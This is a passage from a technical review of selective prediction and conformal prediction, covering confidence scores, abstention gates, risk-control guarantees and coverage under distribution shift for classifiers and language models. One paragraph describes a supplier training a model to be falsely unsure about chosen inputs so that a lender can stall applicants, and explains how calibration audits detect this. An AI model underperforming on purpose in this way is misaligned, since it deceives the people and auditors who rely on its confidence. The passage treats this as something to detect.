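$$g(x)=\frac{\max_k z_k-\mu}{\lVert z-\mu\rVert_p}, \qquad \lVert v\rVert_p=\Bigl(\sum_k |v_k|^p\Bigr)^{1/p}.$$

The division works like a temperature that varies between inputs, so it can change their ranking. For example, logits of (8, 4, 0) give a top probability of 0.982 and logits of (4, 0, 0) give 0.965, but with $p=2$ the new scores are 0.707 and 0.816, which reverses the order. The exponent $p$ is tuned on labelled data to optimise the area under the risk-coverage curve directly.

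After this repair, the EfficientNet could reach a 2% error rate while answering 55.3% of the images. Across the 84 networks, Cattelan and Silva found reductions of up to 62% in a normalised version of the area, using at most one labelled image per class. Once they had tuned the scores, a network's accuracy almost entirely determined its selective performance. So in many of these networks the logits already contained the information that a gate needs, but the softmax obscured it.

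A score can also use the activations inside the network. Gogulapati averaged the activations of correctly classified images in each class to get a centre for that class. The score for a new image was its distance from the centre of the class that the network had predicted. An unusual image should lie far from the centre, and misclassified images did lie farther away on average. Gogulapati also fitted a logistic regression that combined distance with top probability and entropy. The last two columns of this table give the share of test images answered under a guaranteed 5% risk limit, for two calibration-set sizes:

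| Score | AUROC | Errors in the 5,000 most trusted answers | Answered, 250 calibration images | Answered, 1,000 calibration images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top probability | 0.923 | 8 | 70.8% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 | 70.8% | 84.8% |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | none | 62.0% |
| All three combined | 0.881 | 34 | none | 80.6% |

Adding distance made the ranking worse. The entries are "none" because distance placed too many errors near the top to satisfy the strict bound, which at a 5% limit needs at least 171 released calibration answers even if none is wrong. The combined score was still slightly better calibrated with distance than without it, with an ECE of 1.9% compared with 2.6%.

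Gogulapati suggests the regression was at fault, because it maximises likelihood rather than ranking quality, but did not test this. The result comes from a single training run on one dataset, with a very simple distance measure. The experiment used only clean images, so it provides no evidence about distribution shift, despite the name ShiftGuard.

Some methods train the gate together with the classifier, so they can't be used on a frozen predictor. This may be less of a loss than it seems. Cattelan and Silva cite work by Feng and colleagues, who found that after training with several leading methods of this kind, top probability was a better score than the confidence output that the training had added.

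### Scores for free text

For a language model, the closest equivalent to a classifier's top probability is the probability of the whole answer. This is the product of the token probabilities, so it penalises length. A five-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.9 scores 0.59, while a one-token answer with probability 0.6 scores 0.60. The geometric mean of the token probabilities removes this penalty, scoring the two answers 0.9 and 0.6. However, a very low-probability token, perhaps the only one that carries the fact, can then have little effect on the score if the answer also contains many high-probability tokens.

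When semantic entropy is the score, the gate releases an answer only if the entropy is low enough. To compute the entropy, the wrapper has to group sampled answers that mean the same thing. A common test uses a second model to check whether each of two answers implies the other. For example, if the question is where Marie Curie was born, "Poland" and "She was born in Poland" imply each other, so they go into one group.

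The grouping rule matters a good deal. "Warsaw" implies "Poland", but "Poland" doesn't imply "Warsaw", so a rule that requires each answer to imply the other puts them in separate groups. Five samples of each give an entropy of 0.69, while seven samples of "Poland" and three of "France" give 0.61. A threshold between these values would reject the compatible answers and accept the contradictory ones.

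The number of samples also limits how finely the score can rank questions. If the wrapper estimates the group shares by counting ten samples, the entropy can take at most 42 values, and all questions whose ten samples agree tie at 0. If 60% of the questions score 0 and the library wants to answer only 40%, it can't use semantic entropy to choose which of the tied questions to drop.

### The best possible curve and the shortfall

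If a predictor is right on a share $a$ of all questions, the ideal score would put every right answer above every wrong one. The accuracy of the released answers at answer rate $c$ would then be

$$\overline{\text{acc}}(a,c)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c\le a,\\ a/c & \text{if } c>a.\end{cases}$$

With 100 questions and $a=0.8$, the gate could release 80 answers without a mistake. To release 90, it would have to include ten wrong ones, and accuracy would fall to 80/90, or about 0.889.

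Rabanser and Papernot call the distance between this ceiling and the accuracy actually achieved the *selective-classification gap*. In Gogulapati's experiment the network was right on 92.92% of the images, so the ceiling at an answer rate of 90% was 100%. Entropy achieved 96.9%, which leaves a gap of 3.1 points. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to five things:

- Noise in the data. Some inputs don't settle their own answer, and even the best classifier gets some of these wrong.
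- Limits of the model, which makes errors that a better classifier would avoid on the same inputs.
- Ranking error, the accuracy lost because the gate releases the wrong set of inputs.
- Finite data. This uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of evaluation examples.
- Imperfect training, distribution shift and minor faults such as tied scores.

For a frozen predictor, a new score works through the ranking term. If $A_c$ is the set of inputs that the gate releases and $A_c^{\star}$ is the equally large set with the highest $\eta_h$, the term is

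$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c)=\mathbb{E}[\eta_h(X)\mid X\in A_c^{\star}]-\mathbb{E}[\eta_h(X)\mid X\in A_c].$$

It can be zero while the gap is large. If every question has a 0.8 chance of being answered correctly, no ranking is better than any other. Accuracy on the released answers is then 80% at every answer rate, and at an answer rate of 50% the gap is 20 points.

Rabanser and Papernot present the five terms as an error budget, but their theorem gives only an upper bound on the gap, and that bound needs a correction. Their printed formula for the model's limits compares $\eta_h$ with the chance that the label is 1, which penalises a perfect classifier whenever the right label is 0. If the term instead measures the extra error relative to the best classifier, as their description suggests, then noise and model limits together equal the selective risk. The selective risk is never smaller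 than the gap, so these two terms bound the gap without the ranking term. The list is a useful guide to what can go wrong, but an engineer can't use it to work out what share of a gap each cause accounts for.

Their experiments vary the causes one at a time. They gave multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark to two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 language model and used the probability of the first answer token as the score. Going from 4 billion to 12 billion parameters raised accuracy from 59.6% to 74.5% and reduced the gap, averaged over all answer rates, from 10.7 points to 8.2. For the smaller model, the average gap was 1.8 points on the easiest quarter of the questions and 31.6 on the noisiest quarter. They attribute this difference to label noise. However, they sorted the questions by how far people and language models agreed, so some of the "noisy" questions may simply have been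 hard.

### Why rescaling leaves the choice of answers alone

Let $\phi$ be any strictly increasing function. Then $g(x_1)>g(x_2)$ exactly when $\phi(g(x_1))>\phi(g(x_2))$, so rescaling can change the threshold that selects the most trusted 70% of answers, but not which answers are selected. A strictly increasing recalibration therefore can't change the risk-coverage curve, but it can make Chow's rule work properly, because that rule uses a fixed threshold such as 0.8.

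Histogram binning isn't strictly increasing, because it gives every answer in a bin the same confidence. Suppose a bin holds 100 answers and 80 are right. Ranked by raw score, 45 of the top 50 are right and 35 of the bottom 50. If the library can release only 50 of them, choosing by raw score gives 90% accuracy. After binning, the gate has to choose at random, which gives 80% on average. Isotonic regression creates similar ties wherever its curve is flat. Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), still recommended binning as a way to improve the ranking, but Rabanser and Papernot advise against it, citing results by Le-Coz and colleagues in which binning consistently lowered the AUROC.

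Temperature scaling can reorder inputs when there are three or more labels, but in practice it changed very little. Rabanser gives the following figures for three networks on CIFAR-100, averaged over five runs. The gap is again the average over all answer rates, and both measures are in percentage points:

| Method | Small network: gap | ECE | ResNet-18: gap | ECE | WideResNet-50: gap | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
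| Top probability | 8.6 | 14.2 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 8.5 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Self-adaptive training | 8.1 | 11.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Ensemble of five | 6.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

On the small network, temperature scaling removed nearly all of the calibration error and reduced the gap by 0.1 points. Self-adaptive training, which adjusts the labels of uncertain examples as the network learns, left the ECE at 11.6 points but reduced the gap slightly more than temperature scaling did. Ensembles, which average the outputs of five separately trained networks, had the smallest gap every time.

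Both of those methods require training the predictor differently or training more predictors, so neither can be added to a single frozen network. The ensemble's advantage may also come partly from accuracy rather than from ranking alone. Cattelan and Silva cite evidence that ensembles may simply be better predictors, and the size of the gap depends partly on accuracy. For a model with accuracy $a$, an uninformative score has an average gap of $a\ln(1/a)$, which is 4.9 points at 95% accuracy and 25.0 points at 70%.

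Rabanser and Papernot also tried a hidden-state probe, which is closer to a wrapper, on the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18. The probe learned little beyond what the top probability provided on CIFAR-10, but the results on CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs suggested much more room for improvement.

Calibration tests can also expose a dishonest supplier. Rabanser showed that a company can train a model to be artificially unsure about chosen inputs while still getting them right. A lender could use this to send certain applicants into endless manual review without refusing them. The training penalty pushes the model's probabilities on those inputs towards equal values but keeps the correct label slightly more probable than the others, so accuracy doesn't reveal the manipulation. An auditor can detect it with a calibration test if the test data include enough of the affected inputs, because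 the model is right about them far more often than its confidence implies.

### When the threshold fails and when the ranking fails

A change in the questions can hurt a gate in two ways, which need different remedies. In one, the threshold no longer meets the library's guarantee, but the ranking is as good as before. For example, a gate might release two equally large groups of answers, a high-scoring group that is 95% correct and a lower-scoring group that is 75% correct, for a selective risk of 15%. If lower-scoring questions become three times as common as high-scoring ones, the risk rises to 20%. Raising the threshold to release only the high-scoring group lowers the risk to 5%.

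Now suppose both groups are right 70% of the time on the new questions. Any threshold that releases some of these answers gives a risk of 30%, so the library needs a different score. Librarians can tell the two cases apart by checking a random sample of released answers to see whether those with higher scores still contain fewer mistakes. Checking only the withheld questions would not show how accurate the released answers are.

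Rabanser and Papernot measured the gap on CIFAR-10C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to CIFAR-10 images. According to Rabanser, the average gap grew from 0.4 points on clean images to 10.6 at the highest severity. It also grew on Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs. That may well be true, but these figures don't establish it, because the gap can grow when accuracy falls even if the AUROC is unchanged, as the formula for an uninformative score shows.

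Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) give clearer evidence of a ranking problem in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They took a model trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on mixtures of SQuAD and other datasets. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions, so its wrong answers to them could rank above right answers to familiar ones. A gate that used the model's own probabilities could answer 48% of the questions while keeping 80% accuracy on those it answered. At the same accuracy, the share answered rose to 56% when they trained a separate error predictor on examples that included some unfamiliar data, though not from the datasets used in the test. The library could do the same without knowing what its readers will ask next, as long as it has labelled questions from outside its usual range.

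Cattelan and Silva found that the methods for repairing scores that helped on ordinary ImageNet also gave considerable gains on shifted images. The rescaled confidences in the previous section, by contrast, could become worse than the raw ones under severe shift. But a score that still ranks answers well after a shift doesn't preserve the old error rate at the old threshold. To promise a 5% risk again, the library needs newly labelled questions from the new distribution.

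## Conformal prediction: sets and abstention with a guaranteed error rate

A gate can only pass an answer on or withhold it. With *conformal prediction*, the wrapper can also return a set of labels that contains the true one at a rate the engineers choose, such as 90%. This rate is called the *set coverage*. The guarantee holds for any frozen predictor, however poor, but only on average, so its practical value depends on what the average is taken over.

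### Split conformal prediction

The usual version, *split conformal prediction*, uses a calibration set. The engineers choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$ and a score $s(x,y)$ that is high when label $y$ fits input $x$ badly. (This is the reverse of a gate's score, where high means trusted.) A common choice is one minus the probability that the predictor gives the label. The procedure has three steps:

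1. Compute the score $s_i = s(x_i, y_i)$ of the true label for each of the $n$ calibration examples.
2. Sort these scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.
3. For a new input $x$, return every label that scores no higher than the threshold, $C(x) = \{y : s(x,y) \le \hat q\}$.

With $n=99$ and $\alpha=0.1$, $k$ is 90. Suppose the 90th score is 0.85 and, for a pasted claim, the library's model gives probabilities of 0.70 for "true", 0.20 for "partly true" and 0.10 for "false". The labels' scores are 0.30, 0.80 and 0.90, so the set contains "true" and "partly true". If $k$ is larger than $n$, no calibration score is high enough to serve as the threshold, and the set must include every label. At $\alpha=0.1$ this happens with fewer than nine calibration examples.

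The proof needs only *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the calibration examples and the new case would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. Assume also that no two scores are equal. The true label of the new case has a score too, and by exchangeability that score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$ among all $n+1$ scores. The set contains the true label exactly when this rank is $k$ or lower, so

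$$\Pr(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

In the example this is 90/100. Rounding up adds less than $1/(n+1)$ to the target, so the sets are hardly larger than necessary for the given score.

The proof doesn't assume that the predictor is accurate. Suppose there are ten labels and the scores are pure noise. Each label, correct or not, then has a 90% chance of falling below the threshold, so the sets include nine of the ten labels on average. They still have 90% coverage, but they contain almost no information about which label is correct.

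The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. Long-run coverage varies from one set of 99 independent examples to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

A set with a single label also can't be treated as an answer with 90% confidence, because the 90% coverage is an average over all sets. Suppose half the sets have one label and are right 80% of the time, while the other half have several labels and always include the true one. Coverage is 90% overall, but if the library releases only the single-label answers, one in five will be wrong.

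### Average guarantees and guarantees for groups

Coverage can also differ greatly between kinds of question. If 90% of questions are easy and have 97% coverage, and the other 10% are hard and have 27%, the average is $0.9 \times 0.97 + 0.1 \times 0.27 = 0.90$. The 90% guarantee still holds on average, but 73% of the hard questions get a set that leaves out the right answer.

Ideally, the 90% guarantee would hold for every individual input $x$, a property called *conditional coverage*. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) starts from the known result that this cannot be guaranteed exactly without assumptions about the distribution. More precisely, when inputs vary continuously, any method that has this guarantee without such assumptions must return trivial sets. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control*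 (2025) credits this result to Vovk and colleagues. For example, a trivial method could ignore the input and return every possible label 90% of the time and an empty set the other 10%.

The calibration set almost never contains the exact input in question, so it can't rule out a different label distribution at that input. A method that guarantees coverage for every distribution has to account for this possibility.

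A weaker aim is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all cases. Requiring 99% coverage on average is a crude way to achieve this, because misses are then 1% of all cases, which is at most 10% of the cases in any such group. This makes the prediction sets larger, and Barber and colleagues showed that even relaxed versions of conditional coverage are hard to achieve.

Guarantees are much easier for groups that engineers name in advance. If the groups don't overlap, they can run split conformal prediction separately in each one. For overlapping groups, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, build on an earlier method by Gibbs and colleagues that replaces the single threshold with a function of the input's features. They fit this function by quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile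 instead of a mean. With a small random adjustment, the resulting sets satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\,(\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\} - (1-\alpha))\bigr] = 0$$

for every function $f$ in a family that the engineers choose. If $f(x)$ is 1 for chemistry questions and 0 for all others, the equation makes coverage on chemistry questions exactly $1-\alpha$. The library could add another function for questions from children, and the guarantee would hold for both groups even though some children ask about chemistry. It would still say nothing about organic chemistry alone, and each added group makes the function harder to fit.

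### Conformal risk control

Listing every acceptable free-text answer is rarely practical, so most uses of conformal prediction with language models control some other kind of error. *Conformal risk control*, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, extends the rank argument to any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the wrapper becomes more cautious.

Let $\lambda$ be the level of caution and $\ell_i(\lambda)$ the loss on calibration case $i$. The wrapper uses the smallest $\lambda$ for which

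$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\lambda) + 1\right) \le \alpha,$$

and the expected loss on a new case is then at most $\alpha$. The added 1 is the largest loss the new case could have.

Suppose the engineers also knew the new case's loss and chose the smallest $\lambda^\star$ that kept the average loss over all $n+1$ cases at or below $\alpha$. Because the cases are exchangeable, the new one would have the same expected loss as any other, so at most $\alpha$. The actual rule assumes that the new case has the largest possible loss, so it chooses a $\lambda$ at least as large as $\lambda^\star$, and a larger $\lambda$ can't raise the loss. Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 if the set misses the true label and 0 otherwise. With 99 examples and $\alpha=0.1$, the rule then allows nine misses, which again gives the 90th score.

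### Abstaining when sampled answers disagree

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) used risk control to decide when Google's Gemini Pro model should decline to answer. The model gives one answer at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable next token, and ten more at temperature 0.9. The same model then judges how many of the ten agree with the first. This *match count* scores the first answer, whereas semantic entropy measures the spread of all the answers.

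The gate releases the first answer if its match count is at least $\lambda$. The loss is 1 if the gate releases a wrong answer and 0 if it releases a correct one or abstains, so raising $\lambda$ can't increase the loss. With 800 calibration questions and a 10% limit, the rule allows up to 79 released wrong answers.

They also tried a finer score, the *expected match count*. The model outputs how many of the ten answers match in a single reply, and the wrapper averages the possible counts, weighted by the probability the model gives each. The third score was the log-probability of the first answer.

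The two datasets were TriviaQA, whose answers are short, and Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place, where the model often wrote long explanations. These are the test results with the largest calibration sets, 800 and 3,200 questions. The last column is the third divided by the answer rate:

| Data and score | Limit | Answered and wrong | Abstained | Wrong among released answers |
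| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA, expected match count | 20% | 14.2% | 11.5% | 16.0% |
| TriviaQA, expected match count | 10% | 7.1% | 65.3% | 20.5% |
| TriviaQA, log-probability | 10% | 6.2% | 54.4% | 13.6% |
| Temporal Sequences, expected match count | 10% | 8.2% | 11.7% | 9.3% |
| Temporal Sequences, expected match count | 5% | 3.5% | 33.1% | 5.2% |
| Temporal Sequences, log-probability | 5% | 3.8% | 61.4% | 9.8% |

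The average loss stayed within the limit in every row. On the longer answers, agreement was a much better score than log-probability, which led to nearly twice as many abstentions at the 5% limit.

On TriviaQA with a 10% limit, the gate abstained on every question when it used the plain match count. This implies that on about a tenth of the questions or more, the model gave a wrong answer that all ten samples matched, so even the strictest threshold was too loose. The expected match count could still distinguish between some of these unanimous answers, but it did so badly. When the limit fell from 20% to 10%, the error rate among released answers rose from 16.0% to 20.5%. The rise may be due to chance, since there were only 200 test questions, but at the 10% limit the gate withheld nearly two thirds of its answers with no sign that the rest were more reliable.

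The limit also depends on what counts as a wrong answer. For Temporal Sequences, the language model itself compared each answer with the reference, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tuned the comparison on 100 answers they had checked by hand. They estimated that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points above the measured one, which is as large as the stricter limit.

Like set coverage, this guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so it needs only a small margin. With 800 questions, the rule adds about 0.1 percentage points to the observed loss, whereas Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that holds for 95% of calibration sets, adds 4.3. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues found little difference in practice between risk control and tighter bounds designed for yes/no losses.

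### Controlling the error rate among released answers

A 5% limit on the chance that a question is answered and wrong still allows 25% of released answers to be wrong if the gate answers only 20% of questions. Even a useless score can meet the limit. If the model is wrong on 30% of questions, a gate that releases one answer in six at random keeps the chance at 5%, but 30% of the answers it releases are still wrong.

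The library's readers see only the released answers, so the relevant number for them is the selective risk, the chance of "answered and wrong" divided by the answer rate. Conformal prediction researchers often call this the *false discovery rate*, after the expected share of false findings among those a statistical test selects. Conformal risk control can't limit this ratio directly, because a stricter threshold can raise it, as may have happened on TriviaQA.

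One solution is the binomial bound from selective prediction. Wang, Duan and colleagues, in *COIN* (2026), compute it at each threshold with 95% confidence. They start with strict thresholds and loosen them one at a time, stopping before the first whose bound exceeds the limit. Gogulapati divided the 5% among the attempts, but this is unnecessary if the order is fixed in advance. A bad threshold can then be accepted only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its own test, which has a probability of at most 5%.

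The search has to begin at a threshold that releases enough answers, because at a 15% error limit, a threshold that releases fewer than 19 calibration answers fails even if all of them are right. Taken literally, the *COIN* formula also requires every stricter threshold to pass. The strictest thresholds release too few answers to pass, so the search could not select any threshold.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark. The model was wrong on about 16.5% of questions when it answered all of them. With a 15% limit, the average error rate among released answers was 14.2%, and the gate kept 85% of the right answers. With a 19% limit, the gate kept all the right answers, because the model already met that limit without it. On TriviaQA, the average error rate with a 15% limit was 12.6%.

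One of their comparisons is misleading. A looser bound can't release more answers than a tighter one, yet with Vicuna-13B and a 25% error limit, Hoeffding's bound appeared to keep 92% of the right answers and the tighter binomial bound 79%. The scoring probably caused this reversal, because it counted a trial as zero whenever the test error rate exceeded the limit. The binomial bound lets the gate operate closer to the limit, so chance variation in the test questions makes the error rate exceed it more often.

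The other solution is *conformal alignment*, a method by Gui, Jin and Ren that Wang and colleagues used as their baseline. It trains a predictor of whether an answer is acceptable and uses the output as the score $g$. Each new answer then gets a p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of wrong calibration answers that score at least } g(x)}{n+1}.$$

This is a slightly cautious estimate of how often a question would be "answered and wrong" if the threshold were $g(x)$. For a batch of $m$ questions, the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* sorts the p-values and finds the largest $k$ for which

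$$\frac{p_{(k)}}{k/m} \le \alpha,$$

where $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest. The gate releases the $k$ answers with the smallest p-values. The left side is an estimate of the selective risk, since $k/m$ is the answer rate. If releasing 20 answers out of 100 means accepting a p-value of 0.05, the estimate is 25% and a 10% limit rules it out. At a p-value of 0.02 the estimate is 10%, so the gate can release all 20.

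Conformal alignment controls the error rate on average over batches and calibration sets, while the binomial bound holds for at least 95% of calibration sets. In the CommonsenseQA experiment with the 15% limit, conformal alignment kept only 49% of the right answers. If a score cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, both methods abstain on nearly everything, whereas a limit on the share of all questions answered wrongly would let some unreliable answers through.

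### Deleting unsupported claims

When a long answer contains one false claim among many true ones, withholding the whole answer also discards the true ones. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, delete only the doubtful claims. GPT-4 splits its own answer into claims, and the wrapper scores each claim, removes those below a threshold and has GPT-4 merge the rest into a new text. The best practical score was the number of times a claim reappeared in five alternative answers to the same prompt.

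To set the threshold, people mark each claim in the calibration texts as true or false. Suppose a text has four claims that appear in five, four, three and one of the alternative answers, and only the third is false. Removing it means deleting every claim that appears in three or fewer answers, so this text needs a threshold just above 3 and also loses one true claim. The wrapper finds the threshold each of the $n$ texts needs and takes the $k$-th smallest. By the same rank argument as before, a new text filtered at this threshold contains no false claim with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

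Each shortened text corresponds to a conformal set of all the fuller statements that imply it. For example, the set for "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" includes any statement that names a particular Kentucky farm as his birthplace. Deleting a claim from the text enlarges the set. An empty text makes no claims, so it counts as correct.

Mohri and Hashimoto themselves labelled the claims in 50 texts from each of three datasets. In biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of texts without a false claim from 25–30% to 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share from 78% to 93%. On mathematics problems, removing a tenth of the claims raised it by about 15 percentage points. These samples are small, and when Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on a random 25 texts and tested on the other 25, the share of texts without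 a false claim varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

Cherian and colleagues found that this method deletes too much and that its guarantee can fail for particular topics. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine. To guarantee with 90% probability that the remaining text contained no false claim, the filter had to delete nearly all of the reply. Lowering the probability to 63% let it keep almost the whole reply.

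Over their full set of medical questions, filtering at the 90% level kept an average of 24% of the claims. A learned combination of four scores raised this to 39%. They then let the guarantee vary, choosing a level for each question that would keep at least 70% of the claims. The levels ranged from 50% to 85% and were well calibrated. Of the texts with a stated probability between 70% and 80%, about 70% to 80% had no false claims. Readers get more text, but have to decide whether a 63% guarantee, for example, is good enough for medical advice. The labels are also weak, because GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether a reference answer supported each claim, and language models had written many of the reference answers.

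To study differences between topics, Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo write biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. The available scores tracked whether claims were true less well here, so they allowed up to three false claims per text. With a single threshold, the error rate varied with the popularity of the person's page. Fitting thresholds to groups of similar popularity brought each group's error rate close to the target by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. The least-read group made up 1.5% of the biographies, or about 88 of the 5,890 used for calibration in each trial.

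In *CAP*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2025) also vary the level for each input. They use reinforcement learning to train a policy that chooses between a single answer, a set and abstention, and they report that it maintained 90% coverage. Their theoretical guarantee differs from the split conformal one. It ensures that the policy's measured coverage is a reliable estimate of its true coverage, which would help an engineer detect coverage below 90% but would not prevent it.

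### Selecting whole texts instead of cutting them

Deletion works badly when claims depend on each other. If the filter removes the second line of a proof, the third may no longer follow. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to reasoning by tracking which steps depend on others. According to *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026), such repairs still can't recover a text that has lost too much content.

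Emmenegger and colleagues leave each text whole and calibrate which texts the wrapper may release. A language model scores every claim on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and the product of these scores is the score of the text. Ten claims at 0.95 each, for example, give 0.60. The wrapper samples $M=20$ texts for a prompt, discards those below a threshold, and picks at random among the survivors and an "I don't know" option that has a fixed weight $\beta=0.1$. If $S$ texts survive, the chance of abstaining is

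$$\frac{\beta}{\beta + (1-\beta)\,S/M}.$$

This is 10% if all 20 are kept, 53% if two are and 100% if none is. Raising the threshold can discard a correct text and keep a false one, so the loss on a prompt can temporarily rise. To satisfy the conditions of risk control, they replace each loss curve with the lowest non-increasing curve that stays on or above it.

They compared this with their own version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter on 682 biographies and solutions to 500 mathematics problems, all written by Llama 3.3 70B. Both methods met their targets. On the mathematics problems, the filter left many solutions incomplete once the target for fully correct texts reached 60%, while selecting whole solutions kept far more of them complete.

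The results on biographies were mixed. Among texts that made some claim, GPT-5.4, acting as judge, rated the selected ones as more complete and helpful than the filtered ones. When abstentions were included, it preferred the filter because it rated a shortened biography higher than a refusal. Emmenegger and colleagues also found that the selected biographies were slightly more likely than the filtered ones to contain a false claim. The guarantee permits this because an abstention counts as a correct text. If the target is 80% and a wrapper abstains on half the prompts, 40% of the texts it releases can contain a false claim.

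## Conformal guarantees when the data or the model's settings change

The proof for split conformal prediction assumes that the new true label's score is equally likely to have any rank among all $n+1$ scores. This assumption fails if the new score comes from a different distribution than the calibration scores. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) gives an extreme example in which every calibration score is 0 and every new score is 1. The threshold is then 0, so the sets never contain the true label.

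Once the engineers have fixed a threshold $\hat q$, coverage on new data is simply the share of new true labels that score no higher than $\hat q$. Take the earlier population with 97% coverage on easy questions and 27% on hard ones. When hard questions make up 10% of the total, coverage is 90%. If they rise to 50%, it becomes

$$0.5 \times 0.97 + 0.5 \times 0.27 = 0.62.$$

The wrapper has not changed, and each question is as likely as before to get a set that contains the right answer. Coverage can also rise above the target. Without hard questions, it would be 97%, and the sets would be larger than necessary.

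### Weighting the calibration examples

*Weighted conformal prediction*, which Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019, makes the calibration set resemble the new data. Each calibration example gets a weight $r(x)$, the density of the new inputs at $x$ divided by the density of the old ones. In the example, hard questions get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and easy ones 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. For a new input $x$, the threshold is the smallest $q$ for which

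$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i \le q} r(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} r(x_j) + r(x)} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary split conformal threshold. With 900 easy and 100 hard calibration questions, each group now carries half the weight, and only 62% of the weight lies below the old threshold. The new threshold must be high enough to cover, say, 99% of easy questions and 81% of hard ones, which averages 90%.

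The method restores the exact guarantee under covariate shift if the engineers know $r(x)$. It can't correct for a concept shift such as the change of prime minister, because every weight stays at 1. The old data must also include every kind of question in the new data, because a kind missing from the old data has an infinite ratio.

Uneven weights also waste calibration data. A common measure of this is the *effective sample size*,

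$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i r(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i r(x_i)^2},$$

which is 360 for the 1,000 questions in the example.

In practice $r(x)$ is unknown, so engineers estimate it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives a question a 5/6 chance of being new, the estimated ratio is (5/6)/(1/6) = 5. This requires new inputs but not their answers. It works well with a few input features, but Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* that it is infeasible for raw text because the space of possible prompts is too large.

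### How much coverage a shift can remove

Barber, Candès and colleagues took a different approach in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2023), which bounds the damage without assuming a particular kind of shift. Engineers choose fixed weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1, usually higher for calibration examples that they expect to resemble the new case. Let $S$ be the list of all $n+1$ scores and $S^i$ the same list with the $i$-th calibration score and the new score swapped. Then

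$$\text{coverage} \ge 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j+1}\, d_{\text{TV}}(S, S^i),$$

where $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the scores are exchangeable, swapping two of them changes nothing, every distance is 0 and the usual guarantee returns.

In the example with equal weights, the distance is at most 0.4, because 40% of the population has moved from easy to hard. The bound therefore guarantees at least 50% coverage, which is loose, since actual coverage is 62%. The library can't compute the bound on its own because, as Lin and colleagues point out, the distance depends on the scores of the new true labels, which nobody has yet.

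Lin and colleagues combined both ideas for language models. They convert each prompt into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, and train the old-or-new classifier on these lists. They also replace the new prompt's own weight $r(x)$ in the formula with the largest weight in the calibration set. Without this change, a very unusual prompt could make the wrapper return every possible answer. If the calibration weights add up to 1,000 and the new prompt has a weight of 200, the new prompt takes 17% of the total. The calibration data then holds only 83%, so no finite threshold can reach 90%. The change keeps the sets informative, but the guarantee is no longer exact, because their theorem subtracts a distance term like the one above.

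The experiments covered 16 open language models and 17 subjects from the MMLU benchmark. For each of the 272 ordered pairs of subjects, calibration used the first subject and testing used the second, with a target coverage of 90%. With standard conformal prediction, every model had pairs with coverage well below the target, and for several models more than half of the pairs fell short. Weighting raised the median coverage of every model and made severe shortfalls rarer, but modestly increased the size of the prediction sets.

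Larger sets alone would raise coverage, so Lin and colleagues checked where the gains occurred. They were largest for the pairs on which the standard method had done worst. This is encouraging but inconclusive, because a uniformly higher threshold could produce a similar pattern. A pair that already has 99% coverage has almost no room to improve. A fairer test would raise the standard method's threshold until both methods had the same average set size, and then compare them.

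### Groups mixed in unknown proportions

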